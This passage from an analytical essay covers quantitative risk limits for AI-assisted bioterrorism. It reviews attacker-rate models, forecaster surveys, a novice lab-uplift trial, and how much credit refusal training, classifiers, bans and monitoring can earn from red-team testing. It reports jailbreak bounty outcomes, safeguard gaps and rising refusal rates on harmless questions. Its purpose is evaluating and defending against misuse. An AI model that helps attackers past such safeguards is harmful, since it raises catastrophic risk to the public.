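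The reasoning is more convincing if the alternative is a model that anyone can already download, because nobody can recall all the copies. Restricting an equally capable model might then mainly inconvenience honest users. Even so, the company should conclude only that its own restrictions would not reduce the risk much, not that the risk is tolerable. It could report the increase in risk both since a fixed date and compared with models already available. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

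### One model or the whole industry

A limit that seems strict for one company can be lax for an industry. If ten developers each caused 0.0001 attacks a year, together they would cause 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years. A limit for each model would be looser still, because a company could get a new allowance with every release.

However, adding up the companies' estimates can overstate the risk, just as adding up the estimates for one company's products can. Suppose ten companies with equally good safeguards each expect the same 2 attackers to use their model. If each attacker chose only one model, the expected total across all ten companies would still be 0.0001 attacks a year. If attackers tried every model in turn, the total could approach 0.001, depending on whether a method that failed against one model also failed against the others.

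A regulator could require all the companies to use the same estimate of attempts and then check their total risk. Companies acting alone can't do this, because they don't know how well their competitors' safeguards work or how many attackers will try several models. Whoever sets the limit also has to say which dangers it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators once had a limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 × 10⁻⁶ for all three combined. Applying the new limit to each danger separately by mistake would allow three times the intended risk.

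### Whether benefits can justify more risk

Regulators often allow more risk from activities that bring larger benefits. The American nuclear regulator considered the risks of coal, the main alternative for producing electricity. Shipping regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate aviation's economic benefit per death, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a company's revenue might reflect very little of the value of a scientific discovery.

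A simple comparison of lives can also support conclusions that few people would accept. Suppose a model helps doctors save 1,001 lives a year, and its release causes one attack a year that kills 1,000 people. The release saves a net one life a year, but it is hard to imagine a government approving it. One reason is that the developer could probably keep most of the medical benefit while giving attackers less help. The relevant benefit is therefore the part that a safeguard would remove, which may be much smaller than the total. If vetting biologists prevented half the attacks and delayed only a few harmless projects, the 1,001 lives saved would not be a reason to reject the vetting.

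Koessler and colleagues suggest considering benefits when setting the limit. In many safety regimes, once the limit is set, a company can't justify exceeding it by citing the benefits of a particular project. This prevents the company from claiming an especially valuable use whenever a model turns out to be too dangerous. But whoever sets the limit then has to predict the benefits. A limit set before anyone knew that a model could help design a vaccine might be too strict, so there should be a public way to revise it.

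Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. The calculation can also hide who bears the risk. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, a British guide from the process industries, notes that the people who benefit from an activity may not be the people it could harm. A company's customers and shareholders might gain a great deal from a biology model, but if someone used it to cause a pandemic, most of the people who died would never have used the model.

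### Limits for people who didn't consent

HSE allows workers ten times as much risk as the public. One justification is that workers are paid and have some choice about their jobs, whereas a plant's neighbours have the risk imposed on them. People who have never used an AI model are more like the neighbours, so they have a reasonable claim to the stricter limit. They also can't reduce their risk by choosing a safer product.

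One objection is that a company that profits from a release shouldn't decide how much risk strangers have to accept. This is more practical than the view, held by some people, that nobody may impose a risk of death on others without their consent, which taken literally would also forbid driving and generating electricity. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, but they still encourage companies to set limits in the meantime.

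In Britain, elected politicians set the framework for major industrial hazards after taking advice from experts and consulting people who might benefit or be harmed. HSE has also published its reasoning. In 1988, on the recommendation of a public inquiry, it compared the risks of nuclear power with other risks to give the public an accurate account of them. It later consulted the public on extending the approach to other industries. Voters can see the limits and press for stricter ones, though this isn't the same as every person at risk giving consent.

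AI developers have no equivalent that covers everyone they might harm. A pandemic that began with help from an American model could kill people in any country, most of whom had no vote on American or European rules. An international agreement could give their governments a say. Without one, a national regulator could at least give foreign deaths the same weight as domestic ones when it sets a limit. If it counted only domestic deaths, it would treat a model that caused 1,000 deaths abroad as having caused none.

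## Whether attempts and their harm can be estimated

A limit on the frequency of attacks is only useful to a developer who can estimate that frequency. The fictional company assumed 2 serious attempts a year and multiplied that figure by every other number in its budget. Anterola and colleagues gave no figure for biology because nobody has observed enough sophisticated attacks. Other researchers have tried to produce one from historical records, surveys of forecasters and a laboratory experiment with novices.

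### What fifty quiet years can show

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. If such attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−λ*n*). This falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3, which gives the earlier upper bound of 0.06 a year for a fifty-year record. The record is weak evidence about rates below that. The chance of fifty years without such an attack would be 61% at a true rate of 0.01 a year and 93% at 0.0015 a year. The record is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower rate, although the higher rate is nearly seven times the lower. Ruling out 0.01 a year with 95% confidence would take 300 years without such an attack.

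The bound also holds only if conditions stay the same. If AI models began making attacks easier three years ago, only those three years are evidence of the present rate, and the bound rises to one attack a year. A company that needs to know the number of attempts can't get it from the bound, which covers only successful attacks. Fifty years without a successful attack could include no attempts or hundreds of failed ones.

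Records of failed plots help a little. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 48 were by lone individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of whom obtained one. But the public record leaves out many plots that police stopped quietly or that people abandoned. It contains about 8 American incidents this century involving the poison ricin, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that the true figure was above 10 a year.

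### A model of lone attackers

Righetti estimates the risk that an individual, or a group of up to five people, will build a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six quantities:

*A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D* = expected deaths a year

*A* is the number of people with enough money to try. *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who could also obtain the materials, avoid the police and release the virus. *R* is the share who would try in a given year, and Righetti defines trying as spending at least a month on it. *E* is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and *D* is the number of people the epidemic would kill.

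He estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. He then imagines an AI system without safeguards that passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to produce an influenza virus. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security experts rates as satisfactory. The arrows show how his central estimates change.

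| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also carry out the rest (*O*) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The chance of an epidemic after a release is 20%, and an epidemic kills an average of 2.5 million people. Neither changes. (Righetti is inconsistent about *O*. His table gives 26% for science graduates, but his text says he raised the figure to 50%, because anyone who succeeds in the laboratory is probably unusually capable.)

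The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The probability rises only sevenfold, while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. The PhDs are the most likely to try, but AI only doubles their chance of success.

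These headline results are medians from a simulation, so they don't equal the product of the central inputs. The results are lopsided, with a median of 14,000 expected deaths a year with AI and a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the average is well over 50,000, several times the median. A developer that wants to compare expected harm with a limit should use the average.

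The model covers only one kind of attack. It leaves out governments, larger groups and anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system this capable.

### Intent and the size of the epidemic

The model multiplies its inputs, so making any of them ten times larger for all three groups makes the answer ten times larger. Most of the uncertainty in the answer therefore comes from the inputs with the widest ranges. Righetti identifies two: how many biology PhDs would try, and how bad the worst epidemics could be. His 90% range for each spans a factor of 100.

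He uses natural epidemics to estimate deaths. Most of the historical and survey estimates he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but much of that comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million. Excluding epidemics that large lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. A terrorist might choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest, although someone who intends to kill would probably avoid the mildest.

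The evidence on intent is much worse. Righetti tries four ways of estimating how many people would attempt such an attack each year:

- Among past plots, he counts about two cases in 30 years of people with science degrees who might have pursued an epidemic virus if they could. This gives about 0.01 attempts per million people a year.
- Americans have made about 32 known attempts or plots to assassinate their president since the Second World War, or roughly 0.1 per million people a year. Righetti guesses that attempts to cause an epidemic, worldwide, are about as common.
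- Multiplying the number of people who hold certain extreme beliefs by the share who act violently on such beliefs gives between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million. He treats this as a lower bound.
- Forecasters' answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. He treats these as an upper bound, since some people seem to have misunderstood the question.

His estimate for graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between those from the first two methods. Better research might not improve it much, because violence can come in waves. Jihadi attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and people with no connection to an organised group carried out half of them. Governments may have secret intelligence that would help, but a company would have to ask for it.

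Intent can also change with ability. In Righetti's model, if the share of science graduates who can make a virus rose to 10%, with everything else unchanged, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year, but graduates were no more capable than today, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. Measuring only an AI model's effect on ability could therefore badly understate the risk.

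### What counts as an attempt

The estimated number of attempts depends on who counts as an attacker. If people who lack the skill to carry out an attack are as likely to intend one as people who have it, Righetti's central inputs imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, close to the fictional company's figure of 2. People without a science degree would make most of these attempts, and nearly all would fail. Counting only people who could carry out the attack gives about 0.01 attempts a year, or one per century.

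The company can use either count if it pairs it with a matching chance of success. An analyst who took the 2.6 attempts from one source and the chance of success for capable attackers from another would overstate the risk by a factor of about 260, and the opposite mistake would understate it by a similar factor.

The number of attempts also depends on how much effort counts as one. Righetti estimates that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles, so of those who put in a month, about a third last three months and 8% last a year. But forecasters thought that a graduate's chance of making a virus rose from 0.8% after three months to 7% after a year, so people who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the predicted successes. A company that counted only efforts of at least a year would report about a twelfth as many attempts as one that counted every effort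 of at least a month, but its count would still include most of the predicted successes.

A model can make many more attackers successful only if it helps them quickly. Most attackers would give up within six months, and an unaided graduate has little chance of succeeding in that time.

### What forecasters think

Surveys can estimate the whole risk without separating it into steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute asked them for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

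The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had safeguards against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the 0.4% estimate also assumed that frontier models were closed, so that nobody could download one and remove its safeguards.

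Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' own answers then implied a risk of about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 other forecasters and experts, the median was still 0.3%. The samples differed, and the second question also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even with these differences, the comparison suggests that people may raise their estimates much more for an imagined test result than for a real one.

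In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that a quarter of the 77 respondents put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, or one in 20,000 years, while another quarter put it at 1% or more. Both surveys also include accidents, such as laboratory leaks, so their estimates would not show how often people attempt attacks even if all the respondents agreed.

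The medians are not independent evidence for Righetti's 0.15%, although they are close to it. He used the institute's first survey to estimate several of his inputs. He also asked six experts and five superforecasters to review his model, and they read his reasoning and numbers before giving their own. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, while his rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. The six experts' median expected deaths rose by 2,000 a year, from 5,000 to 7,000, while his estimate rose by 12,000. The reviewers' individual answers varied so widely that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

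### A trial with novices

Researchers can directly measure one input, which is how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

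The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that combined results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success less likely or more than twice as likely. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so AI probably helped people get further even when they did not finish.

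The trial is useful evidence about the models of mid-2025. Righetti's scenario requires the share of graduates who succeed to rise by 10 percentage points. A standard calculation from the trial's results gives a range for the true change from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7, so a 10-point rise is unlikely for those models and tasks. The comparison is loose, however, because his scenario concerns influenza and a three-month trial.

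The trial can't be used to calculate a figure for the models of 2026, because it tested earlier ones. Those models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which held people back in the DNA assembly task, and a newer model might not make those mistakes. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed its lower threshold is compatible with the trial, since the judgement concerns a later model and the trial measured completed laboratory work.

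The trial also differed from a real attack in some ways that made success easier and others that made it harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to hide anything or buy suspicious materials. But they worked for only 39 four-hour sessions, while forecasters expect most successful attackers to persist for at least a year. None of the participants wanted to hurt anyone, so the trial could improve the estimate of *L* but not of *R*.

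The results surprised most of the people Parry and colleagues surveyed. Their median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. After respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half left their estimates unchanged.

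They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models. When asked to imagine that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. A fivefold improvement in the laboratory would only slightly more than double their estimate of the risk. This is plausible, because many of the outbreaks they had in mind would not involve novices, so a developer can't simply multiply the risk of an attack by the improvement it measures in a trial.

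### Hacking leaves more evidence

Cyberattacks are much easier to study because criminals carry them out all the time. If independent incidents occurred at a steady rate of 1,000 a year, chance would usually move the yearly count by no more than about 6% either way. A company could detect a doubling of that rate within months, whereas a doubling from 0.0015 to 0.003 epidemics a year could go undetected for centuries.

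Security analysts have for years quantified these risks with standard methods such as Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which estimates how often attackers strike, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that such methods assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. An AI system that finds a new kind of vulnerability, or carries out attacks by itself, could make old figures misleading.

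SaferAI's quantitative models of AI-assisted hacking start from scenarios that trace how an AI's ability leads to harm. An analyst can use known attacks to check parts of such a model, such as how often criminals who break into a network go on to extort money, but still has to estimate what the AI adds. Anterola and colleagues, for instance, assumed that a highly capable model would add 5,000 ransomware attempts a year. If recorded attempts did rise by that much, the cause could just as easily be a new criminal gang or better reporting by victims.

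Plentiful data on ordinary crime are also of little use for estimating the rarest attacks. A developer could use thousands of ransomware incidents to estimate how much a typical one costs, but not how often somebody will shut down a country's power grid. There are too few attacks of that kind to estimate from, as in biology.

### Why suspicious accounts are not attempts

AI companies can see what people ask their models, a source of data that earlier analysts lacked. They can count and publish the number of accounts they ban for dangerous questions. But the same question about a virus could come from a student, a novelist, a safety tester or a terrorist, and a request to find a flaw in software could come from its owner or a thief.

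Suppose a company has 10 million users, 2 of whom are planning a biological attack. Its classifier flags both, and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000. The company flags 1,002 accounts, and 0.2% of them belong to attackers. If it makes the classifier more sensitive and wrongly flags one harmless user in 5,000, the total nearly doubles to 2,002, although the number of attackers hasn't changed.

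Investigators could read the conversations and remove most of the innocent users from the count, but the remaining number would still be hard to interpret. One attacker might open five accounts, while another might use a competitor's model or ask only innocent-looking questions. Some people who write about mass murder also have no plan to act.

In cybercrime, investigators can sometimes confirm an attempt later by matching an account to a victim. This is rarely possible in biology, because almost nobody gets far enough to leave evidence outside the conversation. Still, if a company that assumes 2 attempts a year finds three people in its records who have ordered equipment and described whom they want to kill, its assumption is probably too low. Finding none doesn't show that the assumption is too high.

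### Which inputs are known within a factor of ten

Righetti's 90% ranges show how unevenly the uncertainty is distributed. The last column divides the top of each range by the bottom.

| Input | 90% range | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with enough money | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 |
| Science graduates with enough money | 10 million to 40 million | 4 |
| PhDs who could make the virus | 5% to 50% | 10 |
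| Graduates who could make the virus | 0.1% to 4% | 40 |
| Graduates who could also carry out the rest | 10% to 70% | 7 |
| PhDs who would try each year, per million | 0.03 to 3 | 100 |
| Graduates who would try each year, per million | 0.003 to 0.3 | 100 |
| Releases that start an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 0.1 million to 10 million | 100 |

By this measure, the number of potential attackers and the chance that a capable attacker carries out the plan are each known within a factor of ten. Three other quantities are known less precisely: the share of potential attackers who would try, the number of people an epidemic would kill, and the ability of science graduates, the group that AI might help most.

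Some of the narrow ranges may understate the uncertainty. Righetti's estimate of the chance that a release starts an epidemic is based largely on private conversations with experts. In the forecasting survey, answers about whether a suitable virus design already exists formed two clusters, one high and one low. A figure of 20% may be a reasonable compromise between the clusters, but that doesn't mean the true value is probably near 20%.

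More trials would help estimate ability. If Righetti's ranges for science graduates are roughly lognormal and independent, the highest estimate of how often this group would attack is about 600 times the lowest. Measuring their laboratory success exactly would reduce that ratio to about 180. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from not knowing how many of them would attempt an attack.

A better model could account for how the inputs depend on each other. Someone skilled enough to make a virus is also more likely to manage the rest of the attack, so Righetti raises *O* by hand. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which represent such links explicitly and update the estimates as new evidence arrives. But a network requires more estimates. If success depends on three yes-or-no conditions, experts have to supply eight probabilities, one for each combination, and they already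 struggle to estimate one reliably.

Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, even though the EU, in its Code of Practice, asks companies to use "state of the art" methods. They also distinguish problems caused by missing data from those caused by conceptual disagreement or uncooperative institutions. Estimating intent involves all three problems, because few attempts are on record, researchers define "attempt" differently, and intelligence agencies may hold the best information.

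Righetti's AI scenario adds about 0.009 epidemics a year before safeguards, so meeting the fictional company's limit of 0.0001 would take a 90-fold reduction. His 90% range for the increase is about 0.001 to 0.1 a year, so the required reduction could be from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. A single safeguard credited with a tenfold reduction would be enough only at the bottom of that range.

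## How much credit one safeguard can earn

A developer that claims credit for a safeguard can test the claim by paying people to attack it and counting how many succeed. If *n* independent attack campaigns all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the safeguard's failure probability is below about 3/*n*. The same rule limits what we can infer about terrorism from fifty years without an incident.

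### How many campaigns a claim needs

| Credit | Highest failure probability | Campaigns needed if none succeeds | Campaigns needed if one succeeds | Hours of testing if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 30 | 46 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 300 | 470 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 120,000 |

The last column assumes that each campaign takes 40 hours. Justifying a tenfold credit then takes one person about seven months of full-time work, while justifying a thousandfold credit takes 60 people working full-time for a year. Few people are good at breaking AI safeguards, so even a rich company would struggle to hire that many.

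The campaigns also have to be independent and resemble real ones. Thirty testers who work from the same list of known jailbreaks may provide little more evidence than one. The testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers they represent, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

### Why testing alone can't support very strong claims

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For somebody with no prior opinion about the program, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

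*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. So the engineer would have to test the program for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion hours without a failure. By the same reasoning, a developer whose classifiers have survived 300 campaigns has an even chance that they will survive the next 300, but only a 10% chance that they will survive the next 2,700.

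A stronger claim needs some other reason to trust the software, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual reasons weak. One is the developer's track record. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If its models are similar, a company whose safeguards held for four earlier models could claim a probability of 5/6 that they will hold for the fifth. Another reason is a generous safety margin, which works for bridges because a bridge that can carry 100 tonnes can also carry 50. Software has no comparable measure of stress, and a classifier that blocks an elaborate jailbreak may miss a simple one.

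*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) rejected many readers' belief that earlier work by the same two researchers had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show about software. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made it possible to run far more tests, but engineers then had to worry more about whether the test equipment could recognise a failure. AI developers face the same difficulty if they use other models to attack their safeguards and grade the results. If the grading model overlooks half of all successful attacks, 3,000 campaigns with no recorded success support a claim that the failure probability is at most 0.002, not 0.001. If it overlooks every attack of a certain kind, more campaigns of that kind add no evidence.

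*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the experience of aviation and nuclear power to AI. Because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works, developers have to test it from the outside, with methods such as red teaming, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". They think a system that could do great harm needs different methods from an everyday one, rather than more of the same tests. One possibility is a guard, a separate component that checks what the main system does and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Classifiers do the same job, but they are learned models too, so developers still have to test them from the outside.

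Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from the useful claim drawn from it. If nobody broke a safeguard in 1,000 hours of testing, that is a measurement. Using it to claim that at most one attacker in ten will break the safeguard requires a further argument about who the testers were and how they worked. Most published results on AI safeguards are measurements that still lack this argument.

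### Refusing plain requests

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is the largest public comparison of how models refuse dangerous requests. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 biology questions. A model should refuse to answer 398 of them for the general public: 249 that could contribute to a catastrophe and 149 about legitimate research that somebody could misuse. It should answer the other 144, many of which are harmless but close to the boundary. The researchers put each question ten times to 52 models from ten developers. Unless a developer's own filter had blocked the request, three other models voted on whether the answer contained the requested information.

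Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most cautious models also refused more harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, whereas most models answered more than 98%. The mistaken refusals were mostly on questions near the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so they would affect virologists much more than schoolchildren.

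The 96.4% result does not justify claiming a failure probability of 0.036, and so a credit of nearly 30, because the questions were plain requests, each asked in a fresh conversation in English. Marshall and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or longer conversations, and an attacker who is refused will usually try something else. The failures also cluster. One theme, kept anonymous for safety, accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous questions that the four most cautious models answered. Those models answered up to 83% of the questions on that theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. The safeguards would therefore do little to stop an attacker who needed help only with that theme.

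The scores also mix two safeguards, because a request counts as refused whether the model declined it or a separate filter blocked it. An analyst who used the BioTIER score to credit refusal training, and then used another test to credit the filter, would count the filter twice.

The score can also understate how safe a model is. An incomplete answer counts as a failure to refuse if it contains some of what the user wanted, and nobody checks whether it is correct. A model that gave useless answers to every dangerous question would score zero, even though it helped nobody.

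BioTIER is therefore better at ruling out credit than at establishing it. If a model answers a third of plain requests, its refusals can't earn tenfold credit, because an attacker can often get an answer just by asking. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam ranked second of 13 models but still answered more than a third of the dangerous questions, refusing 64.6%. Even a score of 96% shows only that a model has passed the easiest test. Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on adjustments to the model itself with letting a fox guard the henhouse. Refusal training on its own deserves no credit without evidence that it withstands determined attackers.

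### Classifiers under attack

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the company's classifiers. Testers competing for a bounty looked for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many checklist items as the answer from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak was "high-risk" if it worked on more than five questions and universal if it worked on all eight.

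| Version | Testers' requests | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then a thorough one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production version had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 requests. Treating this rate as the failure probability would overstate the credit, at almost 200,000, because an attacker makes thousands of requests. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version, or about 43 campaigns of 40 hours. With one successful campaign in 43, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the classifiers fail in less than about 11% of campaigns, which is almost enough for a tenfold credit.

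Even that depends on the assumed length of a campaign. The successful tester needed 30 hours. If real attackers would work for 100 hours, the same testing effort makes only 17 campaigns, and the upper limit rises to about 25%, which gives a fourfold credit. Neither calculation is a proper test, because the testers did not work in campaigns of equal length and may have shared ideas.

The evidence that the production version is better than the previous generation is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the previous generation's rate of discovery, 198,000 requests would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty between some of the tests.

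A more serious problem is that the testers may be less capable than some attackers. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result can therefore support some credit against attackers no better than the bounty hunters, but none against experts.

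The scoring ignores partial success, so a jailbreak that fully answers five of the eight questions is not high-risk. That may be reasonable for a novice who needs help with everything, but five answers could be more than enough for a trained biologist. But a jailbroken model may also give worse help than the unrestricted model. Two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The developer could argue that this loss also deserves credit, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that degrade answers less.

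Honest users seem to be refused very rarely. The production version would have refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). But this is an average across all users. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the refusals fall on them, 5% of biology requests are refused. The refusal rates on BioTIER's harmless questions and in overall traffic therefore measure different effects on honest users, and a company should report both.

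A test result also applies only to the product tested. The production version's first check reads signals from inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may not work equally well with another model. The same model may reach users through several products with different safeguards. When Anthropic's classifiers were off on contractor platforms for almost a year, bounty results from its other products did not apply to those platforms.

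### Bans, identity checks and monitoring

Developers publish far less about the safeguards that act on people, so there is hardly any public data for judging whether those safeguards work. Counts of banned accounts don't show this. GovAI observes that there is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective.

An identity check that detects every forged passport can still let an attacker in. If three in ten would-be attackers had no criminal record and registered under their own names, the check would fail in at least 30% of campaigns. To measure how often it misses false identities, the company could pay testers to register with them. But testers can't legally buy stolen identities, so the check's failure rate in these tests would be only a starting point.

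Banning an account helps only if the company detects the attacker and bans him before he gets what he needs. A fair test would therefore have testers run whole attack campaigns and measure how many lead to a ban, how much the testers have learned by then, and how many regain access within a week.

Monitoring needs a similar test because flagging an account prevents harm only if someone acts on the flag in time. A company could hide 30 simulated campaigns in its ordinary traffic without telling the staff who review flagged accounts. If the software flagged 27 campaigns but the staff closed only 15 in time, monitoring would have failed to stop half of them. It would earn a twofold credit, even though the software detected 90% of the campaigns.

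Restricting dangerous help to vetted scientists looks more promising because it would exclude most attackers from the start. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for research that is useful but open to misuse. They also note that scientists may share their logins, that institutions differ in how closely they supervise people, and that confirming someone's identity doesn't establish their intentions. Anterola and colleagues assumed their figures for vetted access, and no public test supports them.

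### When credit should expire

An engineer can work out how often to test a relief valve because it wears out gradually, but a safeguard for an AI model can change overnight, sometimes without announcement. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models, using the same questions and grading as in the first run only weeks earlier.

| Model | Dangerous questions refused in May | In July |
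|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini improved because Google had started blocking requests with a separate filter, and Gemini still answered almost as many harmless questions as before. Grok and GPT-5.5 became more permissive. A safety case that used GPT-5.5's result from May would have been out of date by July, even though the model's name was the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that scores can change from one day to the next.

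Even improvements can make old evidence unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing a fault may introduce a worse one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military control system, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Jailbreak patches probably follow the same pattern, starting with tricks that many people would have found and moving on to tricks that hardly anyone would.

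A company should therefore give each credit an expiry date and also end it early when something relevant changes. The main events are:

- The company releases a new model, retrains its classifiers or changes how readily they block a request.
- It opens a new way to reach the model, such as another product, or exempts a group of customers.
- Somebody publishes or sells a jailbreak that works on this model or a similar one.
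- The model becomes more capable, so that an incomplete answer is worth more to an attacker.
- A routine check, such as a daily run of fixed questions, gives a markedly different result.

A company that patches every day can't repeat every test after each patch. As a compromise, it can check small changes against a stock of known jailbreaks and run the full set of campaigns only after large changes and at the expiry date. Checking against known jailbreaks can show that a patch has reopened an old weakness, though it can't reveal a new one.

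The need to renew credit is a strong reason to keep it modest. If a company needs six full tests a year, a tenfold credit requires about 7,200 hours of testing a year, and a thousandfold credit requires 720,000. Even if a company could run 3,000 campaigns once, it would probably change its model before the last one finished.

### Withdrawing credit

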